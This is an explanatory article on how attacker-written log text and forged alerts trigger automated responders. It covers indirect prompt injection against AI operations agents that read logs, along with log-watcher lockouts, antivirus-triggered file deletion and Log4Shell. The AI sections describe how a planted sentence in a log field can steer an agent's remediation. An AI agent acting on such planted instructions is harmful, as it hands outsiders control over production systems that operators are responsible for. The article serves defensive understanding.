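# When monitoring systems trigger action: forged logs and alerts as commands to automated responders and AI agents

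## Monitoring systems and the automatic responses they start

In computing, monitoring is the continuous recording of what a system does, so that its operators can notice faults and attacks and find their causes. A monitoring system collects telemetry, which consists of the logs, metrics and traces that a system records about itself. It sends a message called an alert when the telemetry matches a rule or looks abnormal. Alerts used to go to people, but many now go to software, which may block a network address, add servers, or start an AI agent that looks for the fault and repairs it. An automated response is an action that software takes because of an alert or a log entry, without a person deciding in that case.

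Outsiders write part of the telemetry. For example, a web server records what its visitors send, and anyone can visit. Outsiders can therefore sometimes choose what the responder does through what they send, without having a password or breaking into anything.

### From a failed request to an action

Suppose a visitor to an online shop fills in a delivery form and the shop's program cannot read the postcode. The server answers with status code 500, the standard code for an internal error, and adds an entry to its log, a running list of events. The entry contains the time, the visitor's network address, the page, the name of the visitor's browser, the status code, and an error message that quotes the postcode.

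In that entry, the server supplied the time and the status code, and the visitor supplied the page address, the postcode and the browser name. The browser name is just text that the visitor's software sends, and nobody checks it. A tainted field is a part of a record whose content an outsider can choose. Whether the network address is tainted depends on how the site is set up. A visitor cannot easily fake it on a direct connection, because the server's replies would go elsewhere. But many sites sit behind a relay that passes the original address along as text, and a badly configured server will copy whatever address the visitor wrote there.

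The failure also adds one to the count of failed requests, which is a metric, a number measured over time. The visitor cannot insert text into this count but can raise it by sending more requests that fail. The failure also appears in a trace, which records one request's route through the services that handled it and the time spent in each. The trace contains text, such as the page address, so it has tainted fields too.

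A small program on the server sends all of this to a central store, where engineers search it and alert rules query it every minute or so. Suppose a rule fires when more than 5 percent of requests fail within five minutes. If the shop receives 1,000 good requests in that time, an outsider can trigger the alert by sending 53 failing ones, since 53 / 1,053 is just over 5 percent. Engineers also have good reason to make such rules more sensitive, because they then learn of outages sooner. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells an agent that investigates faults, and gives an example of the advice it may offer, which is to lower the alarm threshold for a critical login system from 15 failures over 20 minutes to 3 failures within 5. After that change, an attacker needs only 3 failures instead of 15 to set off the alarm.

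When the rule fires, the monitoring system writes an alert that often includes a few sample log entries, and with them the visitor's text. It commonly sends the alert by webhook, a web request that one program makes to another when something happens. According to AWS, the webhooks that start an investigation by its agent carry a code computed from a shared secret. The code proves that the monitoring system sent the alert, but it doesn't identify who typed the postcode in it.

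| Step | Who can write | Who can read | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log entry, metric, trace | The server; the visitor, through tainted fields and repeated failures | Staff and programs on the server | Nobody yet |
| Central store | Any program with permission to send records | Engineers, alert rules, AI agents | Nobody yet |
| Alert rule | Engineers | The monitoring system | The monitoring system, by calling a responder |
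| Alert | The monitoring system, which copies in sample entries | Staff on call, the responder | Staff on call |
| Response | Engineers, who set the responder's rules and permissions | Staff, afterwards | The responder, which can block, restart, add servers or change code |

The power to act grows from the top of the table to the bottom, and the visitor's text can pass through every row unchanged.

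### Why the record keeps the visitor's words

Deleting that text would end much of the trouble, but the shop needs it. If an entry records only that a postcode was invalid, the engineer can't tell whether the field was empty, held a foreign postcode, or was full of stray symbols from a copy and paste. The input that broke the program is the best clue to why it broke, and if the request was an attack, the input is also evidence of it.

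Operators can cap the length of a field, encode odd characters and remove personal data, a step AWS asks its customers to take before they store logs. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking a tool's output against its expected form, so that a sentence in a field meant for true or false stands out. This works for fields with a narrow type, but an error message is free text by design, and a postcode that crashed the program is almost by definition something the program did not expect.

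*AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes Detectr, a Google system whose entire input is text written by outsiders. It gathers social media posts, support tickets and forum messages, groups them with a language model and sends outage reports to the responsible teams. Detectr catches faults that the metrics miss, and its earlier warnings have spared customers hundreds of hours of disruption. The Google engineers reason that the effort of writing a complaint filters out noise. That is plausible for annoyed customers, but less so for someone with a script and a few hundred accounts. Detectr's reports go to teams, though, so a person still has to act before a false complaint can lead to a change.

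### Three ways to misuse the path

Telemetry injection means causing a system to record text or values that an outsider has chosen. Its oldest form is log injection. Many logs are plain text files with one entry per line. If a server logs a visitor's browser name without checking it, and the name contains a line break, the file gains an extra line. A program that reads the file later treats this line as a separate event, so the visitor can forge an entry about something that never happened, perhaps with somebody else's network address in it. Encoding the line break prevents this, as does storing each entry as a set of labelled fields. Neither helps if the central store accepts records from any sender, because an outsider can then submit a complete, correctly formatted false entry.

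An outsider can also create a real condition that the monitor reports accurately. Every record of the 53 failing requests, for example, is accurate, so no check on the records will find a fault. The damage comes from the response, such as when a site rents more servers to handle traffic that doesn't come from customers. Whether the attack is worthwhile depends on amplification, the harm done by the response divided by the effort needed to trigger it. Such harm can also occur without an attacker. Papapanagiotou and colleagues list among the risks of AI in operations that a system built to react to anomalies may worsen them or start a cascade of failures.

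The remaining method is to place instructions in a true record. For example, a visitor can send a browser name that contains instructions for whatever will read the log, and the server correctly records what was sent. A person ignores the instructions and a rule that counts failures doesn't process them, but a language model can carry them out.

An attacker can combine these methods by sending requests that fail. The failures can trigger the alert that starts an agent, and the requests can carry text that the agent then reads. The taxonomy of Zhang and colleagues classifies instructions in tool outputs as prompt injection and telemetry tampering as data poisoning, but in a monitoring system one web request can do both.

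### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone who lacks its authority gets it to use that authority for them. Norm Hardy, a programmer, coined the term in 1988 with a story about a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run. The compiler had permission to write in a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file for its debugging output. One user named the billing file in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user had no right to change those records, but nothing in the system limited the compiler's permission to the purpose for which the operators had granted it.

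An automated responder is in the same position as the compiler. The visitor is allowed to send requests, the server to log them, the monitor to raise alerts, and the responder to restart servers. Every permission check passes, but none of them determines who wanted the restart.

How much an outsider gains by triggering an automated responder depends on how much choice the responder has. A fixed script performs one action, so an outsider who can trigger it can choose when it runs and perhaps what it acts on. Microsoft presents its Azure SRE Agent, which repairs faults in Microsoft's cloud, as an improvement on fixed scripts because it weighs what it finds and may respond to the same symptom with a restart in one case and more capacity in another. The agent can run any command in Azure's command-line tool that its permissions allow. This flexibility helps with ordinary faults, but it also gives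 anyone who writes some of the evidence some influence over which action the agent takes.

### Indirect prompt injection

An operations agent is a language model with tools that diagnoses faults in running systems and proposes or carries out remediation, the change that ends a fault or an attack. The field is called AIOps. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical case. A service becomes slow after a software update. The agent looks up recent changes, runs a few queries on the logs, metrics and traces, proposes a remedy such as undoing the update, and passes the proposal through checks before anything changes. The agent often reaches the monitoring system through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI agents to outside tools and data sources. The text that each query returns goes into the model's input.

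Indirect prompt injection consists of placing text where a language model will read it as data, so that the model acts on it as an instruction. Zhang and colleagues describe prompt injection as a breach of the boundary between data and instructions. A database can enforce this boundary strictly. A careful programmer sends it a query with a blank and sends the value for the blank separately. The database fixes the meaning of the query before the value arrives, so the value cannot become a command. A language model instead receives the developer's instructions, the operator's question and the fetched log lines as one sequence of tokens, or short pieces of text, and computes its next words from the whole sequence. Developers put markers between the parts and train models to give the developer's part priority. Models then have a strong tendency to do so, but the right text can sometimes overcome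 it.

Models are also more inclined to follow text near the end of their input, where tool results often appear, and a very long result can crowd out the original instructions, as Zhang and colleagues point out. An outsider who can send many requests has some control over how long the result is.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that on InjecAgent, a 2024 test, an agent built on a leading model of the time followed planted instructions in about a quarter of cases. The paper adds that manipulated telemetry can steer AIOps agents, as it did in the AIOpsDoom attack described later. Defences have improved since 2024, so that rate is a poor guide to current models. AWS, for example, relies on models protected by classifiers that detect injected instructions. But its guide also makes customers responsible for ensuring that connected data sources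 hold trusted data, and for allowing only trusted users to access the systems that produce logs. A company can restrict access this way for its staff, but not for visitors to a public website, whose text enters the logs when they visit.

Labelling text by its origin offers limited protection. Shah and Kathrotia report an experiment in which a single planted line defeated a simple check of origin on most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. The remedy was to have the software around the model attach the label when a tool returns its result, and to ignore any claim of origin inside the text. But this label would only identify the log store as the source, and the log store contains both text the server generated and text the visitor supplied. Separating the two would require labels on individual fields.

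### How far operations agents are deployed in 2026

Large vendors sell these agents as finished products, and an alert can start one with nobody present. AWS Ops Agent, formerly DevOps Agent, automatically opens investigations from incident tickets and alarms. Until August 2026, its tools were read-only, except that they could open tickets and support cases. AWS's *Document history* records that AWS added "directed actions", which change live systems, on 25 August, and on 14 September added triggers that run a customer's own agent when a webhook arrives. AWS states that no change runs until a person approves it. Resolve AI, a smaller vendor, sets the same rule in *Mitigation Actions* for its own product, whose supported actions include silencing alerts.

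Microsoft lets customers choose whether its Azure SRE Agent needs approval before it acts. *Run Modes* describes a Review mode, in which the agent proposes actions and an administrator approves them, and an Autonomous mode, in which the agent acts at once and reports afterwards. A new agent starts in Review, but an incident response plan, which governs how the agent handles incidents, defaults to Autonomous. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents (those in live systems that customers use) and for security alerts, so a customer who keeps the default in a plan for such incidents goes against that recommendation. At Google, Papapanagiotou and colleagues distinguish AI Alert, which only reads data and adds context to alerts within about two minutes, from AI Operator, which may take mitigating actions. On their scale of autonomy from L0 to L4, human approval is no longer required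 at L3 in specific, well-defined scenarios.

Surveys suggest wide use of AI agents, though most come from companies that sell monitoring or network products. In Dynatrace's *The pulse of Agentic AI in 2026*, 72 percent of respondents used agents for IT operations and software delivery, but all 919 leaders polled were already involved in building or deploying agents. Cisco (2026) found agentic AI in production at 51 percent of organisations in a survey about running networks, and 24 percent endorsed full autonomy without human oversight. *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations* (Kobie, 2026) reports a survey by the monitoring company Riverbed in which 90 percent wanted autonomous IT operations within two years, but 77 percent said their organisation was unwilling to let AI make operational decisions without human approval.

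Plumb (2026), *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, gives the most direct figure on unapproved changes, though it covers AI agents of all kinds. Of 140 respondents in August 2026, 27 percent already let some low-risk agents change production systems without human review. Among those whose organisations use autonomous agents, the share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20 percent in July to 42 percent in August. Respondents were self-selected and differed between the two months, so the 27 percent is a rough estimate and the trend is less reliable still.

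Human approval covers fewer steps than these figures imply. The agent reads the logs, including any text planted in them, before a person sees its proposal. In one pipeline that AWS demonstrates, an alarm starts an investigation, the findings go to a coding agent that writes a fix, and the only human step is to approve the finished code change. Microsoft's Review mode requires approval for changes to Azure infrastructure, but the agent can send emails and chat messages and query outside data sources without approval unless the customer adds further rules. There is also little research on the more autonomous systems. Bilal and colleagues found 13 evaluated operations systems in the literature up to August 2026. Eight were read-only, and the other five could propose changes or carry out limited ones. No study had tested a complete sequence of proposal, independent check, execution and rollback.

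## Log watchers that block addresses and scanners that delete files

Administrators often control internet servers through SSH, a protocol for logging in to a distant computer. Programs that guess passwords attack these servers constantly. In the 2000s administrators began to run small tools, such as DenyHosts, BlockHosts and fail2ban, that read the login log and block any address with too many failed attempts. Because these tools only blocked addresses, an outsider who could mislead them could choose only whose address they blocked.

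### How a failed login becomes a block

When a login fails, the SSH server adds a line to its log with the time, the username and the address the connection came from. The tool compares each new line with a set of regular expressions, patterns that describe text. A pattern might require the words "Invalid user", then anything at all, then "from", then an address. If the line matches, the tool takes whatever text is in the address position and adds one to that address's count. Once the count reaches a threshold, the tool adds the address to a file of refused hosts or to the firewall.

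The server gets the address from the connection itself, but the username, which comes just before it in the same line, is a tainted field. Usernames in a login attempt can contain spaces, so an attacker could try to log in under a name that included the word "from" and somebody else's address. The line then held two addresses, and the pattern determined which one the tool extracted. DenyHosts 2.5 could pick the wrong one, as Grant reported in *CVE-2006-6301*, a bug report that quotes the public vulnerability record.

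The developers of DenyHosts and fail2ban fixed their handling of usernames, but attackers could also control other fields in the log. Cid (2007), in *Log injection*, showed that an attacker could mislead DenyHosts 2.6 without attempting a login. A program that connects to an SSH server first sends its protocol version. If it sends something else, the server logs an error that quotes the text it received. One DenyHosts pattern matched an unrelated message, about users whose group may not log in, anywhere in a line. An attacker could therefore send a copy of that message, containing a victim's address, in place of the protocol version. After five repeats, the default threshold, DenyHosts blocked the victim's address. The attacker's real address appeared at the end of the same line, but the pattern did not extract it.

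Cid then put the word "all" where the address should be. DenyHosts copied it into the file of refused hosts, where "all" means every address, and the server stopped accepting SSH connections from anyone.

The other two tools had the same weakness. Fail2ban 0.8 searched for a message about refused administrator logins anywhere in a line. BlockHosts 2.0.3 also read the logs of a file transfer server, where a username could imitate the end of one entry and supply a false address. NVD's *CVE-2007-4322 Detail*, the US government's record of the BlockHosts flaw, lists both the SSH and the file transfer routes. Cid disclosed an interest as the developer of OSSEC, another tool that reads logs and blocks addresses. The fail2ban and BlockHosts developers accepted the findings and released patches, so the findings do not depend on Cid's word. DenyHosts had no official patch when the paper appeared,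 although the fix was to add one character, a dollar sign that ties the pattern to the end of the line.

Similar mistakes kept appearing. LWN's *fail2ban* (2009) describes one involving the host name that a lookup returns for an address. The address's owner can set that name, and a name containing something like an address could mislead one of fail2ban's patterns. In December 2013, Grohne (2013) reported on the oss-security mailing list that DenyHosts was again open to crafted usernames, this time blocking both the false address and the real one. The last DenyHosts release dated from 2008, so Debian, which distributes the tool with its version of Linux, had to repair its own copy.

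### Forged traffic and true records

Even a perfect pattern fails if the address in the record is false. Ptacek and Newsham (1998) had raised this problem years earlier in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, a study of intrusion detection systems, which monitor network traffic for signs of an attack. Some of these systems also closed connections or instructed a router to drop all traffic from the offending address.

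A sender can put a false source address on a packet. This rarely works when the two sides must first exchange messages, but many attacks need no reply. An attacker can send a flood of packets that appear to come from the victim's own DNS servers, the machines that translate names into network addresses. If a detector responds by blocking the apparent source, it cuts the whole network off from its DNS servers.

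Ptacek and Newsham also observed that a stronger automatic reaction lets an attacker do more damage. A detector that only closes suspicious connections can harm those connections, while one that rewrites router filters can cut off a critical service. Routers can also store only a limited number of filters, so an attacker can use up the space with fake attacks and leave no room for a filter against a real one. They concluded that some kinds of attack may never justify an automatic reaction, because anyone can stage them from a forged address.

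Current software still reflects that advice. Debian's *jail.conf*, fail2ban's standard settings file, includes a rule for DNS requests sent over UDP, a protocol with no handshake. The rule is switched off, with a warning that it could give an attacker an easy way to deny service to a chosen victim.

### What a lockout costs the attacker

Under the defaults in the same file, fail2ban bans an address for 10 minutes after 5 failures within 10 minutes. If an administrator has added a badly written pattern that lets an outsider forge failures from the address of a company's office, five forged lines lock the office out for 10 minutes. To keep it out, the attacker has to send five more lines each time the ban ends, or about 30 an hour.

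Two optional settings, both meant for persistent attackers, mean this takes much less effort. One doubles the length of each repeat ban, so six bans last 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 minutes, or 10.5 hours in total. The other, a rule called "recidive", bans an address for a week on every port if fail2ban has banned it five times within a day.

| Setting | Forged lines | Access lost |
|---|---|---|
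| Default ban, once | 5 | 10 minutes |
| Default ban, renewed 62 times | 315 | 10.5 hours |
| Doubling bans, six in a row | 30 | 10.5 hours |
| Five default bans, then the week-long ban | 25 | A little over a week |

The office loses 2 minutes of access per forged line under the default rule and almost 7 hours under the week-long ban, roughly 200 times as much. The attacker can send all 25 lines in about 40 minutes. If the staff share one address, as is common in offices, they all lose access together.

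### Repairing the log watchers

Stricter patterns have worked well against remote attackers. GitHub Security Lab tried the username trick on fail2ban 0.11.2 in June 2021, and the tool extracted the real address. Fail2ban's SSH patterns now have to match the whole line, so text inside a username can no longer pass for a complete message.

Writing such patterns takes care, however, and administrators often write their own. Fail2ban's *Developing Filters* tells them to try injecting an address themselves and to keep the attempt as a permanent test. It also shows how a pattern can be too strict. If a pattern assumes that a command contains no spaces, an attacker can avoid a ban by typing one. If a program writes the same message with an address in one case and a username in another, no pattern can distinguish an address from a username chosen to look like one, so the program itself has to change.

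Stricter patterns also don't stop forgeries by people who have an account on the server. On many systems, any user can add a line to the system log, including a perfect copy of an SSH failure. GitHub Security Lab confirmed that this still works and suggested that it might be a reason not to install fail2ban on, say, a server shared by a class of computer science students.

The security researcher Tavis Ormandy saw this as one reason to reject the whole approach. Replying to Cid on the Full Disclosure mailing list, Ormandy (2007) called such tools "fundamentally flawed" because they had full control of the machine and acted on text from strangers. Ormandy preferred to require strong passwords and ignore attempts to guess them, but said that anyone who insisted on blocking should at least read btmp, the system's separate record of failed logins, instead of the text log. Cid (2007) agreed that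 every automated response carries serious risks, but objected that administrators could not read btmp from a central location, as they could with ordinary logs.

Ormandy's side of this argument is stronger wherever the administrator can make guessing useless. Before recommending fail2ban, GitHub Security Lab gives the same advice as Ormandy, to turn off passwords and accept only cryptographic keys, which nobody can feasibly guess. Blocking then adds little protection. His argument is weaker for mail servers and websites, whose users still log in with passwords they chose themselves.

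Where a tool still blocks addresses, a list of addresses it must never block limits the damage. Fail2ban exempts the server's own addresses by default and lets the administrator add others. Obvious ones to add are those of the office, the monitoring system and the DNS servers in Ptacek and Newsham's example. The list can't cover customers, whose addresses the administrator doesn't know in advance, and an attacker who gets onto a listed machine can keep guessing passwords without being blocked. The list also protects only if the tool checks what it is about to block. In Cid's attack on DenyHosts, the entry "all" blocked every address, including the exempted ones.

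Bans that expire undo accidental lockouts without anyone having to notice them, and they free space in the firewall. A deliberate attacker can keep an address blocked by forging more log lines. In the example above, this took 30 lines an hour, which is trivial for a script. Lengthening the ban for repeat offenders reduces the number of lines the attacker needs, because the tool counts how often an address has appeared in the log, whether or not its owner ever connected.

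### Malware signatures planted in ordinary files

Blocking an address cuts off its access for some hours. Security software that deletes files can do more lasting harm, and outsiders can mislead it in much the same way. Many virus scanners look for byte signatures, short sequences of bytes that occur in known malware. Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues (2017), in *Automatically Inferring Malware Signatures for Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks*, extracted such signatures from antivirus software and warned that carelessly written ones can let attackers use the software to carry out attacks.

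Tomer Bar and Shmuel Cohen of SafeBreach, a security testing company, extended the idea to attacks over the internet in *EDR = Erase Data Remotely by Cooking Unforgettable (Byte) Signature Dish* (2023). They tested endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, which watch individual computers for attacks and remove what they find. They cut pieces from malware that Microsoft Defender recognised until only the signature that triggered the alarm was left. The shortest useful signature had 15 characters, most of them punctuation, and was harmless by itself.

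They then sent a web server a request with the signature as the browser name. The server logged the request, and Defender deleted the log. On a website with a registration form, a new user could choose the signature as a username. The site stored the name in its database, and Defender deleted the entire database. The method worked against MySQL, MariaDB, PostgreSQL, SQLite and MongoDB.

*EDR = Erase Data Remotely* (Bar and Cohen, 2024) describes more ways to trigger deletions. A failed login with the signature as its username removed the Windows security log, an email with the signature in its subject line removed a local mailbox, and a web page could make Defender delete the visitor's browsing history. Defender also deleted the log of its own detections.

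None of these records was forged. The harm came from a response out of proportion to the evidence. An outsider wrote 15 characters, and the scanner removed a file that also held everyone else's data. A single entry triggered the removal, whereas the fail2ban rule required five lines.

Defender and Kaspersky's EDR product for Linux were the most exposed, and the same signature worked on both. AVG and Avast scanned only files with certain extensions, which left fewer targets. Trend Micro's product reacted only if the signature was at the start of the file, where a visitor can rarely insert text. The attack failed against CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Cortex XDR and SentinelOne. Bar and Cohen attribute this to those products' use of machine learning instead of byte signatures. The result covers only this attack, so other text might still mislead those products.

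### What the vendors fixed and disputed

Microsoft received the first report in January 2023 and issued a patch in April (CVE-2023-24860). The patch stopped the deletion of the Windows event log and several databases, but MySQL tables in an older storage format and the logs of common web servers remained exposed. Bar and Cohen reported these gaps in August, and Microsoft released a second patch in December (CVE-2023-36010).

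The second patch made Defender identify files in the older MySQL format by their first byte and record lengths, and leave them alone. Bar and Cohen got around this check with longer records. They also found that the exception let a known malicious script pass undetected once it was padded to meet the same criteria. Their third report again listed the main databases as exposed, along with the web server logs.

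By then the disagreement was about what counts as a security flaw. Microsoft rated the cases left after the first patch as a moderate denial of service. In its final statement, Microsoft said it had improved Defender's detection, responses and built-in exclusions, and that its approach struck "a good balance" between the risks and what users expect. Kaspersky did not accept that the behaviour was a vulnerability and released no patch, though it planned improvements.

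Techzine's *Vulnerability in Windows Defender leads to data loss* adds that criminals must first have access to the files or databases. In the demonstrations, however, the attacker only needed to fill in a form, as any visitor could. Researchers ran these demonstrations on systems they had set up themselves, so the results provide little evidence of how many real websites would have lost their data. For example, a site that checks usernames for odd punctuation would have rejected this signature.

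Microsoft also pointed customers to a mode in which Defender quarantines suspicious files, moving them to a protected place from which an administrator can restore them. This is a real improvement over deletion for a log, which is mainly kept as a record to consult later, but it helps a working database much less. The website stops as soon as Defender deletes or moves the database file, and stays down until somebody recognises the false alarm and puts the file back. The restored file still contains the 15 characters, so the next scan may remove it again. To prevent that, the administrator has to find and delete the planted entry or exclude the database from scanning, in which case malware could hide there.

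## Log4Shell, where a logging library ran what it was asked to record

In the online shop example, a log entry could cause harm only after a rule, a tool or an agent read it. With Log4j, a library that many Java programs use to write their logs, the harm could start while the entry was being recorded. Versions released between 2013 and December 2021 searched the text they were recording for expressions to evaluate, and one kind of expression could make the server download and run a stranger's program. The flaw, listed in the public vulnerability record as CVE-2021-44228, became known as Log4Shell. Someone who exploited it, often with a single request, could choose what the server did, rather than only which address it blocked, as with DenyHosts.

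### From a browser name to running code

Log4j has a feature called lookups, which are placeholders that it replaces with values. A lookup is written as a dollar sign followed by a kind and a name in curly brackets. One kind, for example, inserts the version of Java running the program. Four design decisions made it possible for attackers to use lookups to take over a server.

The first concerned where Log4j looked for placeholders. Cloudflare, which runs protective relays for websites, explains in *Inside the Log4j2 vulnerability (CVE-2021-44228)* (2021) that Log4j evaluated placeholders both in its configuration and in the lines it logged. The programmer writes the configuration, but a logged line often includes text from a visitor. If a visitor sent a placeholder as the browser name and the program logged it, Log4j evaluated it as though the programmer had written it.

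The second decision was to add a lookup that could fetch data from elsewhere. In July 2013 a member of the open-source community asked for one based on JNDI, the Java Naming and Directory Interface, and supplied the code. JNDI, part of Java since the late 1990s, lets a program find an object by name in a directory, which may be on another machine. The Log4j team reviewed and accepted the code.

The third decision let the visitor choose which server Log4j contacted. Log4j normally added a prefix to the name in a JNDI lookup, which kept the search within the program's own settings, but it added no prefix if the name contained a colon. Full network addresses contain colons, so a placeholder could point to any directory server on the internet, including the attacker's. Most attacks used LDAP, a common protocol for querying directories.

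In the last step, Java handled the directory server's reply, which could refer to Java code stored at another address. In vulnerable configurations, Java fetched and loaded that code. This is convenient when one company runs both the program and the directory, but it let an attacker's code run with all the permissions of the program that had written the log entry.

Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of Log4Shell Exploitation from a Reactive Network Telescope*, attribute the flaw mainly to this design rather than to an ordinary programming mistake. They stress that Log4j treated trusted and untrusted text alike. That first decision is the hardest to defend, because a programmer who wants the Java version in every entry can request it in the configuration.

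The Log4j developers said that automated security tests would not have caught the problem, which is plausible, since the code worked as intended. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts, wrote in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) that a reviewer who knew the security risks of JNDI could have found the problem in 2013, but that the volunteers who ran the project had no resources for such a review. The Board also noted that speakers at a 2016 security conference had shown how attackers could run code through JNDI lookups, a feature Log4j kept for another five years.

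### Why machines far from the internet were exposed

Companies often protect internal machines by refusing connections from outside. This didn't stop Log4Shell, because the company's own systems passed the attacker's text to those machines. Cloudflare gives the example of a customer who enters a placeholder as a first name. The web server stores it in a customer database. Much later, a billing system fails to find the name and logs an error that quotes it. If the billing system uses Log4j, the attack takes effect on a machine the customer could not contact directly.

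The web server in this example could be written in any language. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) therefore applied *Emergency Directive 22-02*, its order to civilian federal agencies, to everything that supports an internet-facing service, including databases, storage and login systems.

Log forwarding gave attackers a particularly direct route, because it is designed to copy visitors' text to other machines. Cloudflare sends its customers logs of the requests to their websites, and many customers process these logs with software that uses Log4j. Levine and Okamoto reported in *Sanitizing Cloudflare Logs to protect customers from the Log4j vulnerability* that the attack pattern was appearing in those logs up to 1,000 times a second. Even if a firewall blocked an attack on the website, the record of it could endanger the log processor. Cloudflare began offering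 customers logs with the pattern altered.

Makers of log software had to protect their own products too. Elastic's *Apache Log4j2 Remote Code Execution (RCE) Vulnerability* (2021) gave customers instructions for Logstash, which collects and forwards logs, and Elasticsearch, which stores and searches them. Red Hat's *CVE-2021-44228* states that the company's logging product contained the vulnerable library inside Elasticsearch, but that Java's security restrictions there prevented attackers from running code remotely.

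The attack also required the vulnerable machine to contact the attacker's server, so many organisations blocked such outgoing connections while they waited for patches. This is a sensible limit for a billing system, which rarely needs to contact unknown addresses.

Filtering the incoming text was less reliable. Lookups could contain other lookups, so attackers could split the word "jndi" into fragments that Log4j would reassemble, and a filter searching for the whole word would miss it. Cloudflare had to keep revising its firewall rules as attackers changed their text. Singh and colleagues found that such disguises became more common over the years.

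### Disclosure and response

Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, reported the flaw on 24 November 2021 to the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit that supports Log4j. Log4j's developers work in public, so from 29 November onward anyone could read their proposed changes. On 9 December, a Chinese security company posted a partly redacted screenshot of a working attack. Apache officially released the fix the next day. The Board thought it reasonable to suppose that somebody had worked out the attack from the test version of the fix, but could not confirm this.

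The flaw scored 10 out of 10 for severity in the US vulnerability database, because an attacker needed no account, no special skill and no help from a user. Developers had built Log4j into other products, so it was hard to find, and Apache had no list of users to warn. *The Race to the Vulnerable* (2022) cites a Google estimate that the flaw affected 17,000 packages in Maven Central, the main public store of Java components, or 4 percent of the total. The count included packages that contained Log4j only through another component they used.

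Five days after disclosure, Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts a second to exploit the flaw. Security researchers were also scanning the internet for vulnerable machines, and defenders often could not tell them from attackers. On 17 December, CISA ordered federal agencies to patch, protect or disconnect affected internet-facing systems within six days, and to assume that attackers had already got in. CISA's *Mitigating Log4Shell and Other Log4j-Related Vulnerabilities* (2021), written with agencies from five countries, warned that some attackers were patching machines after breaking into them, to keep control for themselves, so a patched machine was not necessarily safe.

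One federal department told the Board that it had spent 33,000 hours on the response, about as much as 16 people work in a year. Organisations generally struggled to find where they used Log4j. None of the users the Board interviewed reported finding vulnerable copies through a software bill of materials, a list of a product's components that should, in theory, make such searches quick.

By July 2022, the Board had found less exploitation of the flaw overall than many experts had predicted. Criminals had used it to install ransomware and cryptocurrency miners, but the Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure. It could not say how far exploitation fell short of the predictions, because many victims had not recorded whether attackers got in through Log4j and reporting was mostly voluntary.

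### Four releases in one month

Apache's first fix, version 2.15.0, turned off lookups in logged messages by default and limited LDAP lookups to the same machine. But the lookup code remained, and visitors' text could still reach it by another route.

Programs often attach details such as a login name to all the log entries for one request. A programmer could put a harmless lookup in Log4j's configuration to print that name. Log4j replaced the lookup with the name, which the visitor had chosen, and then evaluated any placeholder inside the name.

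The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache Log4j CVEs* at first described the result as a way to crash a program. The foundation's later list of vulnerabilities rates it critical, with a score of 9.0, because researchers had used it to run code remotely on several operating systems. The limit to the same machine therefore did not hold everywhere.

| Version | Available by | Main change | Problem that remained |
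|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15.0 | 10 December 2021 | Lookups in messages off by default; LDAP lookups limited to the same machine | Some configurations still evaluated visitors' text |
| 2.16.0 | 14 December | Lookups in messages removed; JNDI off by default | A lookup that referred to itself could crash the program |
| 2.17.0 | 17 December | Endless self-reference stopped; LDAP removed from JNDI connections | Someone able to edit the configuration could run code |
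| 2.17.1 | 28 December | JNDI names for database connections limited to local ones | None in this series |

The later problems were less serious. The crash needed an unusual configuration, and an attacker who can edit a program's configuration already has considerable access. But people who had just tested and installed one release had to do it again for the next, and the Board reported confusion and "patching fatigue" among them.

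### How much vulnerable Log4j remains

The Board called Log4j an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer. Download figures from Sonatype, which maintains Maven Central and sells tools for managing components like Log4j, support this. The share of Log4j downloads containing Log4Shell fell from 40 percent in 2022 to 13 percent in 2024, according to SC Media's *Vulnerable instances of log4j still being used nearly 3 years later*. Sonatype's *Log4j in 2025* (2025) reports that the share was still 13 percent in 2025, or about 39 million of 299,643,258 downloads. Among ten large countries, it ranged from 8 percent to 29 percent that year, with India the highest, according to ITPro's *A concerning number of Log4j downloads are still vulnerable four years on*.

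These figures count downloads, not running systems. An automated build may download the same old file every night, and a server installed in 2020 may never download anything again. Singh and colleagues cite an estimate of about 125,000 potentially vulnerable servers in December 2023. That is closer to what an attacker would care about, but the estimate is now three years old.

Attackers, or at least scanners, are still trying to exploit Log4Shell. Singh and colleagues monitored 209 internet addresses in India that hosted no services, so nobody had an ordinary reason to contact them. From December 2021 to October 2025, they recorded 704,407 connections that carried a Log4Shell attempt. The total is a poor measure of the number of attackers, because a few machines produced most of the traffic. In 2023, for example, six addresses in Poland produced 95 percent of it. But a vulnerable server placed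 on the internet in 2025 was still likely to receive an attempt.

### Text that stays text

Unlike filters, the repair was complete wherever people installed it. From version 2.16.0, Log4j recorded a placeholder in a browser name character for character, like any other text. Engineers could therefore keep the visitor's text as evidence, which they would lose by removing outsiders' text from telemetry. Programmers lost little, because lookups in the configuration still worked.

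The developers could remove the code that evaluated lookups in messages because a logger only has to copy text into a file, whether the text is a command or a postcode. That code was a separate, optional part of the library, so they could find it, delete it, and test that placeholders now passed through unchanged.

Developers know of no component they could delete from a language model that would stop it from following instructions in a log but leave it able to understand them. Suppose the shop's program crashed because a customer typed "leave it with the neighbour at number 12" into the postcode field. To explain the crash, an operations agent has to understand the sentence well enough to recognise it as a delivery instruction in the wrong place. The same processing lets a planted sentence influence what the agent does next, which is how indirect prompt injection works. Training can make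 a model much less likely to obey such text, but it doesn't rule this out, whereas deleting the lookup code made the original attack impossible.

An engineer could have a conventional program count failures, compare their times with recent updates, and pass only the numbers to the model. This is safe from planted sentences and may be enough to diagnose a bad update. It wouldn't explain the postcode crash, however, because the model would never see what the customer typed.

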